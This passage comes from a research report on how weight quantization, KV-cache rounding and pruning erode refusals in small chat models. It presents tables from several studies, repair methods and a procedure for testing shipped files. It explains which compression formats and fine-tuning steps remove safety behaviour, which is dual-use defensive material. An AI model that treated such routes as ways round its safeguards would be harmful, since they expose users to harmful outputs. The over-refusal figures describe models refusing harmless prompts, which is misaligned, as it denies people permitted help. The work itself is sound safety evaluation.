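Many methods choose the rounding that changes each layer's output least on some sample text. If $W$ is the original weight matrix, $\hat W$ the rounded one and $X$ the inputs from the sample text, they minimise

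$$\|WX - \hat W X\|^2.$$

Refusals can change even when this error is tiny. Suppose the four weights above compute a single number, and the model refuses when that number is positive. For an ordinary input of (−2, 1, 1, 5), 4-bit rounding moves the number from 3.74 to 3.78. For a harmful request with the input (0, 3, −7, 0), it moves the number from 0.02 to −0.06, and the model answers. Both errors are under 0.1 and barely affect the average, but the second changes the model's response because the number was already close to zero.

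Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, make a similar argument about signal and noise. Refusals seem to depend on a few directions in the model's hidden states. If those directions carry 1% of the average energy, evenly spread rounding noise is 100 times as large relative to the signal there as it is on average. The researchers chose figures of this size to explain their results, so the argument describes a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that it occurs in a model.

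One product can combine three kinds of compression. Weight quantization rounds the model's stored weights once, so the rounding errors are the same in every conversation. KV-cache quantization leaves the weights unchanged and rounds the keys and values, which are intermediate results the model saves for each token so it can use earlier text. These errors depend on the conversation. Pruning removes parts of the model.

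### Refusals from 8 bits down to 2

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, compressed Llama-2-7B in several ways and measured how often each version answered harmful requests. The uncompressed model answered 0.3% of them.

| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, no training | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| LLM-QAT, all weights trained with simulated rounding | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
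| QLoRA, LoRA on a compressed model | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |
| Q-resafe, a repair described below | 1.6% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 12.4% |

With every method, the model became less safe at fewer bits, though for most methods the difference between 8 and 4 bits was small. The jump from 0.3% to 15.1% for LLM-QAT at 8 bits is odd, because rounding to 8 bits hardly alters a weight. LLM-QAT and QLoRA also trained the model on ordinary conversations, which probably caused most of the harm. AWQ involves no such training, so its 10.5% is harder to explain, and two later studies found little change in refusals at 8 bits.

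*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covers six models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and format. Formats starting with Q run in llama.cpp, a popular program for local models, and the digit gives the approximate number of bits. AWQ and GPTQ both use 4 bits here and choose the rounded values using sample text. A "hidden danger" is a copy whose quality score held up while its refusals fell by at least 10 points.

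| Format | Models tested | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal rate, by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Q4_K_M hardly changed refusals, while the other two 4-bit formats sometimes removed most of them. Developers can therefore infer very little about a file's safety just from the fact that it uses 4 bits.

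The refusal rate fell most in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. It fell by 23 and 21 points in the 3B version, and by 16 and 12 in Mistral-7B. This is consistent with small models losing more of their refusals, although only the two Llamas are directly comparable. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that safety varies more between quantization methods in small models than in large ones.

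### Why quality scores can't replace safety tests

Kadadekar mainly asked whether a developer can skip safety tests when quality holds up. One quality measure, BERTScore, compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. In nine of the ten hidden dangers, BERTScore rose or fell by less than 2 points, and in the tenth it fell by 2.1, while refusals dropped by 11 to 68 points. All ten cases stood after Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers as a second judge. Seven of the ten were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, so a quality check would have approved most of those copies even though they refused less often.

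Some of these losses may not come from rounding. The BERTScore of Llama-3.2-1B rose by more than 8 points after compression, and compression seldom improves a model that much. A different chat template or runtime could have changed both the quality score and the refusals. That would weaken the case against AWQ and GPTQ, but the developer would still have the problem, since the template and runtime ship with the weights. The size of a loss also depends on the counting method. The hidden danger at Q3_K_S lost 13.6 points on the main measure, while the judge's scores changed by no more than 8.2 points in that format.

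Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across each model's formats. Each of the 36 pairs of measures correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. Each correlation is unreliable because there were so few formats per model, so the ten individual failures are better evidence.

Copies that refused less also tended to lose their stock opening phrases. A score built from such changes flagged all ten dangerous copies, but Kadadekar calibrated it on the same data. Computing the score also requires the model's replies to harmful prompts, and a developer who has those replies can count the refusals directly.

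### Rounding compared with random noise

Refusals may be so sensitive that any disturbance of the weights would change them as much as rounding does. Kaya (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* In one test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote their replies from the start. In the other, they received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written, to see whether they would continue it.

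Two of the models changed, in opposite directions. With a forced start, the share of harmful continuations from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2% at 4 bits. With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so it had not simply become safer. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

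Kaya then built versions of both models whose weights differed from the originals by the same amount as the 4-bit copies' did, but in different patterns. One version reversed the sign of each rounding error, so a weight that had been rounded up by 0.02 went down by 0.02 instead. Three shuffled the errors within each group of weights, and three used random noise of the same size instead. The table gives the change in compliance, in points.

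| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| The same error, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8 bits | +0.7 | −1.3 |

The random versions produced an average change close to zero, so disturbing the weights does not by itself push either model in one direction. Scaling the real rounding error up or down changed behaviour almost in proportion. With the error at half its real size, Llama's compliance fell by 5.8 points but the probability it gave to ordinary text hardly moved, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the change.

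Kaya concludes that the change depends on the specific rounding error, but this doesn't show that rounding is more harmful than an unlucky draw of random noise. The six random versions of Llama ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the result from actual rounding lies less than two standard deviations from their average. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for having only six random draws. A 4-bit copy may behave much like another random draw, in which case a developer can't predict its effect without testing it.

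The size of the change is uncertain too. The increase for Qwen2.5-3B was 6.2 points based on the judge model's labels and 19.4 points (interval 6 to 33) based on human labels. Much of the disagreement came from replies that the 128-token limit cut off just as they began to comply.

Kaya's Llama results also seem to conflict with Kadadekar's. In one study, AWQ and GPTQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by more than 20 points. In the other, AWQ left the model's compliance with jailbreaks unchanged and GPTQ reduced it by 5 points. Both results could be right, because the studies used different prompts and conversion software. In both studies, Q4_K_M barely changed refusals.

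A model may stop refusing because it no longer detects that a request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these causes in models including Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B and 8B. Before the model writes anything, they decode its hidden states into the most likely words and count those related to danger or refusal. They compare the counts for harmful requests with those for harmless requests that look harmful. Quantising the models to 8 bits had different effects from quantising them to 4 bits.

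### Rounding the stored attention values

Xu and colleagues rounded only the KV cache in eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each token's keys and values had their own scale, and the arithmetic was the same as in the four-weight example. The table gives results for eight of the models on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, and its last column is the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance at 4 bits.

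| Model | Refused, 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Refusals lost at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 63.1% | 58.1% | 35.3% | 7.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62.5% | 18.1% | 35.3% | 18.4% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% | 0.4% |
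| Mistral-Small-24B | 63.4% | 67.8% | 78.1% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 66.9% | 69.4% | 61.2% | 8.8% | 1.4% |

The last column shows changes that cancel out in the refusal rate. Llama-3.1-8B refused 209 requests at 16 bits and 208 at 4 bits, but 11 refusals had become answers and 10 answers had become refusals. At 2 bits, refusals fell by 98, with 151 lost and 53 gained. A model can therefore become less safe without its refusal rate changing, for example if it starts answering requests about weapons and refusing requests for rude jokes.

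Counting only lost refusals can overstate the damage from compression, because it ignores the refusals a model gains. Kaya found that 8-bit weights changed the label on 3 to 10% of replies without shifting the overall rate. Any disturbance to a model changes some labels in both directions, and this measure counts half of those changes as losses.

This matters for the paper's main example of a silent failure. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But 44 new refusals nearly offset the 50 it lost, so the total fell only from 328 to 322 out of 520, a change well within chance. Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a stronger example. Its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, while its perplexity rose only from 5.3 to 6.7.

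Qwen-2.5-7B's collapse was obvious from its perplexity, which rose from 6.5 to about 1,800 at 6 bits and 45,000 at 4 bits. Its IFEval score also fell from 69.5% to 16.8% at 6 bits. At 4 bits it refused 97% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but only 10% of the harmful ones in AdvBench, which would be hard to explain in a working model. Human labels on a sample of 200 replies from four models agreed with the classifier 94% of the time, but labels for a model this badly damaged are still somewhat suspect.

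Larger models seem to hold up better under compression. The 72B Qwen kept its refusals at 4 bits and the 7B Qwen didn't, and the 3.8B Phi was among the first to weaken. Still, the 9B Gemma held up better at 3 bits than the 72B Qwen, so the model family matters at least as much as size. The study includes no models below 3.8B, although the models most likely to run on phones are smaller than that.

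The cache's number format also affects how many refusals are lost. On the vLLM server software, the 7B Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point cache and 7.1% with another, compared with 0.2% when the cache used evenly spaced 8-bit values.

Some fixes are simple. Storing the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits cut Qwen's lost refusals on AdvBench from 90.3% to 1.9%, for 7% more cache memory. For Gemma at 2 bits, using a separate scale for each group of 64 channels (positions in the list of numbers that makes up a key or value) cut lost refusals from 91.8% to 2.7%. The same change hardly helped Qwen. Xu and colleagues offer a diagnostic that finds the most sensitive layer and measures how much finer scales help there. It is less decisive in the middle of its range, where Qwen at 54.5% and Yi at 50% get different recommendations, so trying both fixes may be simpler.

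### Pruning and refusals

Pruning does more damage at these sizes. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed 12.5 to 25% of the layers from four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused 66 to 97% of 100 unsafe XSTest prompts before pruning and 29 to 51% afterwards. They also kept at most 7% of their original scores on school maths and on calling software tools, so many of the replies that no longer counted as refusals may be nonsense rather than harmful answers. The researchers identified refusals by searching for refusal phrases and didn't check whether the other replies were harmful.

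They then retrained the pruned models on a million tokens of answers from the unpruned originals. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the result depended on whether those answers included safety examples. The original refused 97% of the unsafe prompts and 51% of the harmless ones. Retraining with safety examples restored this behaviour, including the over-refusal. The version retrained without them refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. Averaging the rates of correct behaviour on the two sets gives 73% for the original and 72% for the version retrained without safety examples, although that version answers half of the unsafe prompts.

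Ability came back slowly with retraining. Maths scores reached 15–38% of the original after a million tokens and 29–58% after 4.48 million. The retraining data resembled the tests, so recovery on other tasks may be worse.

Compression doesn't always reduce refusals. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned and retrained four models to control household devices, and found that heavy pruning could make ordinary dense models refuse too much. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that chooses which weights to remove in order to reduce unsafe behaviour. The method raised refusals on one set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmless prompts the model refuses.

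Some small models are themselves pruned versions of larger ones. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth has half the layers of its 8B parent and was distilled from it on about 94 billion tokens. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), it scores 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the unpruned model's score. It isn't a chat model, so its developers would have to add safety training after pruning. None of these studies compares the refusals of a finished model of this kind with those of its larger parent. Until one does, it seems more sensible to prune first and do safety training afterwards, because retraining after pruning can change refusals a lot.

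### Repairs before, during and after rounding

A developer can prepare the aligned model for rounding. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, add a few training steps after safety training that test the model under noise. Each step draws a random direction $v$, measures the safety loss $f$ with the weights $\theta$ shifted slightly both ways along it, and estimates the gradient as

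$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v.$$

If the loss is 0.52 on one side and 0.50 on the other with $\beta = 0.01$, the slope along $v$ is 1, and the update moves the weights towards the lower side. Repeating this favours weights that stay safe when they are changed slightly. The updates concentrate on the layers where noise and quantization weaken safety most. The method's theory concerns random noise, but Kaya's results suggest that real rounding error can behave quite differently from average random error.

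Safety-aware calibration changes how the rounding happens. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, rescale and rotate the numbers in a model before rounding them. At full precision these operations leave the outputs unchanged, so they affect only the rounding error. To choose them, the researchers minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{aligned}}\,\|\,q) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{pretrained}}\,\|\,q),$$

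where $q$ is the compressed model's distribution over next tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The first term pulls the copy towards the aligned model and uses the 500 tokens that model finds likeliest. The second pushes it away from the pretrained model and uses the 500 tokens on which the two models disagree most.

The push can move the compressed copy past the aligned model. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the aligned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 90% while the pretrained model gives it 20%. The loss is −0.59 for a copy at 80%, −1.02 for a copy that matches the aligned model at 90%, and −1.68 for a copy at 97%. In practice the rounding error limits how far the method can shift the copy, but over-refusal is the obvious side effect to test for.

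These scores are with both weights and intermediate values rounded to 4 bits, which loses more precision than rounding the weights alone. SafetyBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about safety.

| Model | SafetyBench, 16 bits | Best ordinary method | With the safety-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

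The method recovered about half of the loss on Llama-3.1-8B and very little on Qwen2-7B. Its average scores on 11 ability tests were within about a point of the best ordinary method's. The calibration text was 128 Wikipedia passages, where refusals almost never appear, so the method may be preserving the general effects of chat training more than refusals. SafetyBench can't settle this because it is a quiz, and a model that picks the safe option may still comply with a harmful request.

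Quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to the rounding. The program keeps full-precision weights, rounds them each time the model runs, and applies the updates to the full-precision weights. In the example with four weights, the model failed to refuse the harmful request because 0.04 rounded up to 0.06. If training lowers that weight to 0.02, it rounds to 0 instead. The number for the harmful request becomes 0.36 and the model refuses again, while the number for the ordinary input only drops to 3.72.

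During quantization-aware training, however, the model adapts to whatever the training data contains. Chen and colleagues' LLM-QAT runs on ordinary conversations left Llama-2-7B far less safe than the original. After training on ten examples that paired harmful requests with harmful answers, the 4-bit model answered about 70% of harmful requests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* likewise summarizes earlier work as showing that quantization-aware training tends to weaken safety, while the results for rounding after training are mixed. Developers who use quantization-aware training should therefore include safety data in it too.

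Q-resafe repairs a model that is already compressed. The original model and its compressed copy answer the same prompts, and Q-resafe trains the copy with DPO, using the original's answers as the preferred ones and the copy's as the rejected ones. It changes only the weights that seem to matter most for safety, which it finds by multiplying each weight by its gradient, and it rounds the updates to the copy's format.

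Ordinary DPO on the same kind of pairs worked just as well, bringing the rate after LLM-QAT down to 1.5%, compared with 1.6% for Q-resafe. Q-resafe took 1.2 hours and DPO took 9.6, but updating only selected weights explains only part of that difference, since Q-resafe took 2.1 hours when it updated all of them. A 4-bit copy often gives almost the same answer as the original, so the two answers in a pair may barely differ. That could be a problem, because in the programming study described earlier, pushing a student away from its own nearly correct answers made it less reliable. Chen and colleagues report higher MT-Bench scores after the repair but report no test for over-refusal.

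The researchers also tried a version without training, which keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. This nearly restored the model's normal level of safety under attacks that vary how it samples its answers. But the paper's default is to treat 60% of the weights as critical. If this version used that default, the file would average 11.2 bits per weight, more than an 8-bit model needs.

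### Whether the two losses add up

To find out whether the maths score lost by doing both safety training and compression equals the sum of the separate losses, a developer needs four versions of one model, with and without safety training, each at 16 and 4 bits. Suppose the model scores 60 at 16 bits and 58 at 4 bits without safety training, and 57 and 52 with it. Safety training alone lowers the score by 3 points and compression alone by 2, which sum to 5. But compressing the safety-trained model lowers its score by 5 points instead of 2, so the total loss is 8.

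None of the studies discussed here measures both losses in this way. Kaya, Kadadekar, and Xu and colleagues compressed chat models with whatever safety training their developers had given them. Dhoka and colleagues measured both ability and refusals, but didn't vary the safety training that came before pruning. Wee and colleagues tested the pretrained and aligned versions at 16 bits but compressed only the aligned one.

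Either result is plausible. Safety training may leave a model with narrower margins, so that rounding changes more of its answers. But rounding can undo small weight changes. If safety training moved a weight from 0.04 to 0.05, both would round to 0.06, and any safety gain or maths loss from that change would disappear. The experiment needs about twice as many questions as a single before-and-after comparison of the same precision, because it subtracts one measured loss from another.

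### Testing the file that ships

This procedure follows Kaya's design, with additions from the other studies.

1. Fix everything that ships with the weights: the exact file, the runtime and its version, the chat template, the sampling settings and the cache format. Run the tests on the target phone, or on hardware that gives the same outputs.
2. Run the safety-trained 16-bit model on the same prompts as the baseline. An 8-bit copy in the same runtime is a useful control, since it shows how many answers change when the model is practically the same.
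3. Use plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless prompts that look harmful, and ability tests that match the product. Kaya's 4-bit copies changed about 18% of the labels for the two 3B models. At that rate, the formulas given earlier call for about 450 prompts to rule out a 5-point loss and 620 to show that a rate has stayed within 5 points either way. XSTest alone is too small.
4. Let the replies run well past 128 tokens, count nonsense separately, and read a sample of the replies on which the two models disagree.
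5. For each set of prompts, report how many answers changed in each direction, not just the new rate. Test the difference with McNemar's test and compare it with the 8-bit control. A file passes only if it meets the equivalence test described earlier on harmful and harmless prompts alike.
6. If the app holds long conversations, include some with several turns. With a 4-bit cache, the 7B Qwen lost 75% of its refusals in multi-turn attacks, while Mistral-7B lost none.
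7. If the file fails, try another format before any retraining. Q4_K_M did well in both weight studies, and 8 bits is safer where memory allows. If the cache is at fault, store the sensitive layers at higher precision. After a repair like Q-resafe, repeat the ability tests as well, because DPO can lower them.
8. Keep a second set of prompts for the file that wins. With several formats to choose from, one may pass by luck. A new conversion of the same model, even at the same number of bits, is a new file and needs the whole test again.

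## How small-model developers report the trade-off

Most of the figures so far come from outside researchers or from people presenting a new method. The developers who release small models are in the best position to measure the capability lost to safety training, because they have every checkpoint and can repeat their own training without the safety data. What they publish varies widely. Google describes the safety of its smallest Gemma 4 models only in words. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, gives scores for its 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models after each stage of post-training (all the training that follows pretraining). These scores come close to isolating the effect of safety training, but doing so fully would take a comparison with a model trained without the safety data.

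### Gemma 4 and Olmo 3 side by side

Gemma 4 E2B has 2.3 billion parameters, or 5 billion counting its lookup tables for tokens, and E4B has 4.5 billion, or 8 billion with the tables. Olmo 3 7B comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons at length first. An ablation is an experiment that leaves out one part of the training, here the safety data.

| | Gemma 4 E2B and E4B (July 2026) | Olmo 3 7B (November 2025) |
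|---|---|---|
| Scores before and after post-training, same tests | Not reported | After SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but the base model took different tests |
| Ablation with and without safety data | Not reported | On development models, without safety scores |
| Over-refusal | In words only | After each stage |
| Error bars or seeds | Not reported at these sizes | Average of three test runs, typical spread for each test, no repeated post-training |
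| Safety of the quantized version | Not reported | Not reported |

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by Google's Gemma Team, gives E4B's scores on more than a dozen ability tests, including 69.4 on MMLU-Pro and 96.7 on IFEval. It compares E4B with an older 27-billion-parameter Gemma but gives no scores for E4B before post-training, so readers can't tell what that training added or removed. The only error bars are for human ratings of much larger models.

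### Assurances without figures

The Gemma Team writes that the new models improve on the safety of the old ones "while keeping unjustified refusals low", but "low" could mean 1% or 15%. The supposedly slight rise in over-refusal in the *RealSafe-R1* experiments showed that such adjectives are a poor guide to refusal rates.

One sentence in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* comes closer to describing the capability cost. It reports that adding training data that encourages hedging and refusals improved factual accuracy "without degrading model performance on other metrics", but it doesn't give the measurements. These refusals are also for questions the model doesn't know the answer to, so the result is little evidence about the effect of training a model to refuse harmful requests.

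The missing figures for the compressed models may matter most to a phone developer. Google's mobile format mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights and shrinks E2B from 4.6 GB to 0.8 GB. Google trained the model with simulated rounding and describes the effect on quality as minimal. The compression studies showed that neither the training nor the quality scores guarantee that a compressed model still refuses what the original refused. Google may well have checked this. It did test the models without external safety filters, which is the right way to find out what the weights do on their own.

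Microsoft gives a similar assurance about Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from February 2025. According to the copy of its model card in NVIDIA's *microsoft phi 4 mini instruct*, safety training "had a positive impact across multiple languages and risk categories", judging by refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. The statement includes no numbers and covers only the benefit. The Qwen Team disclosed more about Qwen3-4B, publishing its ability scores before and after safety training in a report on guard models.

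### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In the last stage, programs checked answers to maths, coding and instruction-following tasks, and a judge model scored ordinary chat. Safety prompts made up about 5% of the SFT examples and 10% of the DPO prompts, and the reinforcement learning data had no safety category.

PopQA tests knowledge of obscure facts. The last two rows use WildJailbreak, which has 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts written in the same style.

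| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Safety average | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Disguised harmful prompts refused | 80.9% | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| Harmless prompts in the same style refused | 11.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

The safety average fell by only 2 points from SFT to the final model, but the last two rows show larger changes. The model became much less likely to refuse harmless prompts and also much less likely to refuse disguised harmful ones. Ai2 averages those two results into a single WildJailbreak score, so the changes largely offset each other and the score moved by just 1 point. Refusals of the "do anything now" jailbreak fell from 90% to 75%.

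A high safety average can hide a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from another developer, averages 88.5 in Ai2's safety tests, the highest in its comparison group, but refuses 94% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Ai2 publishes the separate scores, so readers can see this. They could not if a developer reported only the average.

Ai2 reports a single XSTest accuracy figure for harmful and harmless prompts combined, so readers can't tell how often the model refuses harmless ones. The final 7B Instruct model scored 93.2%. If that figure pools all 450 prompts, the model made about 31 mistakes. Depending on how many of those were refusals of harmless prompts, the over-refusal rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 12%.

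The clearest capability loss in the table is on PopQA, where the score fell by 6.6 points during reinforcement learning. Repeated tests of one model typically vary by only 0.2 points on PopQA, so this isn't noise from sampling answers. The other three main Olmo 3 models also lost points at this stage. The 7B Think model lost 1.0, and two 32B models lost 3.5 and 5.1. Across these four models, there's no sign that the smaller ones lose more. Since this stage had no separate safety data, the more likely causes are the heavy emphasis on maths, code and formatting, or a change in how much the model writes when its answer is uncertain.

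Scores from successive training stages can also suggest a safety tax that isn't there. Ai2 started the Instruct model from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. Between the two, the safety average rose from 65.8 to 89.5, while MMLU fell from 74.9 to 67.1 and MATH from 94.4 to 65.1. But the Instruct model had also learned to answer without reasoning first, which probably explains most of the drop in maths.

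### Ai2's experiments with safety data

While deciding what to put in the final mix, Ai2 also ran three experiments comparing development models trained with and without safety data. Two started from the older OLMo 2 and added safety data to a base mix of 100,000 SFT examples, one using a reasoning mix and the other a chat mix. The third removed the safety prompts from a DPO mix of 100,000 pairs. The table gives the score with safety data minus the score without it, so a negative number means a loss of capability.

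| Test | Reasoning SFT | Chat SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +1.4 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| GPQA | −0.9 | −0.4 | −2.1 |
| MATH | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | +1.0 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| HumanEval (coding) | −3.7 | −9.2 | +17.5 |
| IFEval | +5.2 | −5.7 | +4.6 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, judged by a model) | +14.0 | +1.0 | +10.0 |
| Average of all tests in the experiment | +1.7 | −2.0 | +3.3 |

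Taken at face value, safety data helps in two experiments and hurts in one. In the chat experiment, it gave the worst result of the eight kinds of data Ai2 tried adding to the mix. A reader could cite that result as proof that safety data reduces capability, or cite the DPO column as proof that safety prompts make a model better at programming.

The other rows of Ai2's results undermine both readings. HumanEval scores varied widely whatever the team changed. In the DPO experiment, giving more weight to coding prompts lowered the coding score from 68.5 to 51.7, about as much as removing the safety prompts did. In the chat experiment, adding instruction-following data lowered HumanEval by 8.6 points, and adding maths data lowered IFEval by 7.7, more than adding safety data did. Ai2 found that HumanEval scores vary by about half a point when the same model is retested, so most of these swings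 must come from training. Each mix seems to have been trained only once, so the results can't show whether the cause was the data, luck in a particular run, or a change of answer format.

The steadier tests are more informative. MATH scores hardly changed in any of the three, and MMLU rose slightly each time. GPQA fell each time, but by amounts within its usual variation. These results are some evidence that adding safety data in these proportions doesn't cause a large loss of maths or exam knowledge. They don't show whether coding or instruction following suffers, and Sun and colleagues found the biggest losses in instruction following.

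Three features of the design limit what the results can show about how much safety data reduces capability. The ablation results include no safety scores, so they don't show how much the data improved safety. The two SFT experiments added the safety examples on top of the base mix, so the models with safety data also trained on more examples. And the chat mix came from Ai2's earlier fine-tuning data, which probably already included some safety examples. Ai2's aim was to choose a data mix, and it was unusually open about how it did so.

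### Why a higher score after post-training proves little

A developer might reply that the finished model beats the base model on every test, so safety training can't have cost much. But safety examples are usually a small part of post-training, and the rest of the data exists to raise scores. Let $S_{\text{control}}$ be the score of a model with the same post-training minus the safety data. Then

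$$S_{\text{final}} - S_{\text{base}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{base}})}_{\text{gain from other training}} - \underbrace{(S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{final}})}_{\text{cost of safety data}}.$$

If a base model scores 50 and the finished model scores 62, safety and preference training may have taken nothing from the score, or it may have taken 6 points from an 18-point gain produced by the rest of the training. The published scores are the same in both cases. Only a control model trained the same way but without the safety and preference training can distinguish them, and developers have no reason to finish or release one.

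For Olmo 3 7B Think, a gain in one training stage hid a loss in an earlier one. Its IFEval score fell from 77.9 to 75.9 during DPO, then rose to 88.2 during reinforcement learning, which included 30,000 prompts with the same kind of checkable instructions that IFEval uses. A reader who saw only the first and last scores would see a 10-point gain and miss the drop. About 6% of the DPO data was safety prompts, so safety training didn't necessarily cause the drop.

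The gains from other training are large enough to hide a serious loss of capability from safety training. Starting the Instruct model from the Think checkpoint raised its average score on ten tests by 3.3 points, including gains of 4.7 on GPQA and 5.6 on MATH. Safety training could have erased that entire gain, and the model would still have scored as well as one trained without the Think checkpoint.

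Developers also shape capability and safety during pretraining, which makes the base model an imperfect baseline. Ai2 mixes instruction data and reasoning examples into the last part of pretraining because they improve the base model, by 5.6 points on maths in one comparison. Google filters Gemma's pretraining text partly to reduce unsafe output. Microsoft removed some information, such as football results, from Phi-4-mini's pretraining data to leave more of the small model's capacity for reasoning, according to NVIDIA's *phi 4 mini instruct*, another copy of the model card. Comparing the base and finished models would miss any knowledge lost that way.

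Scores from before and after post-training are hard to compare when the test format differs. Ai2's base model scores 66.9 on MMLU and the final Instruct model 69.1, but the base model is given five worked examples and picks an option, while the Instruct model gets no examples and writes out its reasoning, so the 2-point difference can't be read as a gain. Format can change a score by far more than 2 points. When Ai2 put the special markers of a chat template into a trial run of late pretraining, the model's GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0 because it kept writing the markers in its answers and the scoring program couldn't read them. With the same template in ordinary text, the model scored 46.

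### Why developers disclose so little

Ai2 reports that testing took 10 to 20% of its compute budget while it was developing the 7B recipe. Its reinforcement learning runs were too long and expensive for it to try every combination of data, and the run for the 7B Think model originally took about 15 days. Repeating all of post-training without safety data, with several seeds, would be a heavy burden for a small institute.

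Compute is a weaker excuse for omitting a control at the SFT stage, because a developer who can pretrain a model has enough compute to run one. Fine-tuning the 7B Instruct model took 3.4 billion tokens, about 0.06% of the roughly 6 trillion used in pretraining. That is around 100 hours on one H100 running at 40% of its top speed, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

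A second obstacle is that safety training is rarely a separate stage. Microsoft's *Phi 4 mini instruct* describes SFT and DPO as serving both precise instruction following and safety, so there may be no checkpoint from just before safety training. The method behind it, described in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), is a "break-fix" cycle in which Microsoft trained the model, had people attack it, and used the failures to train it again. After a few rounds, many models could serve as the baseline. Developers could still report scores from the first and last rounds, which would show whether ability had slipped.

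Incentives probably matter too, although no developer here gives them as a reason for withholding results. Ai2 says it doesn't love the style of answers that do well on AlpacaEval, but that a smaller lab needs the attention high scores bring. A table of points lost to safety training doesn't bring that attention. If only one developer publishes such a table, its model looks worse than its competitors' models even if it lost fewer points.

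### What outsiders can work out for themselves

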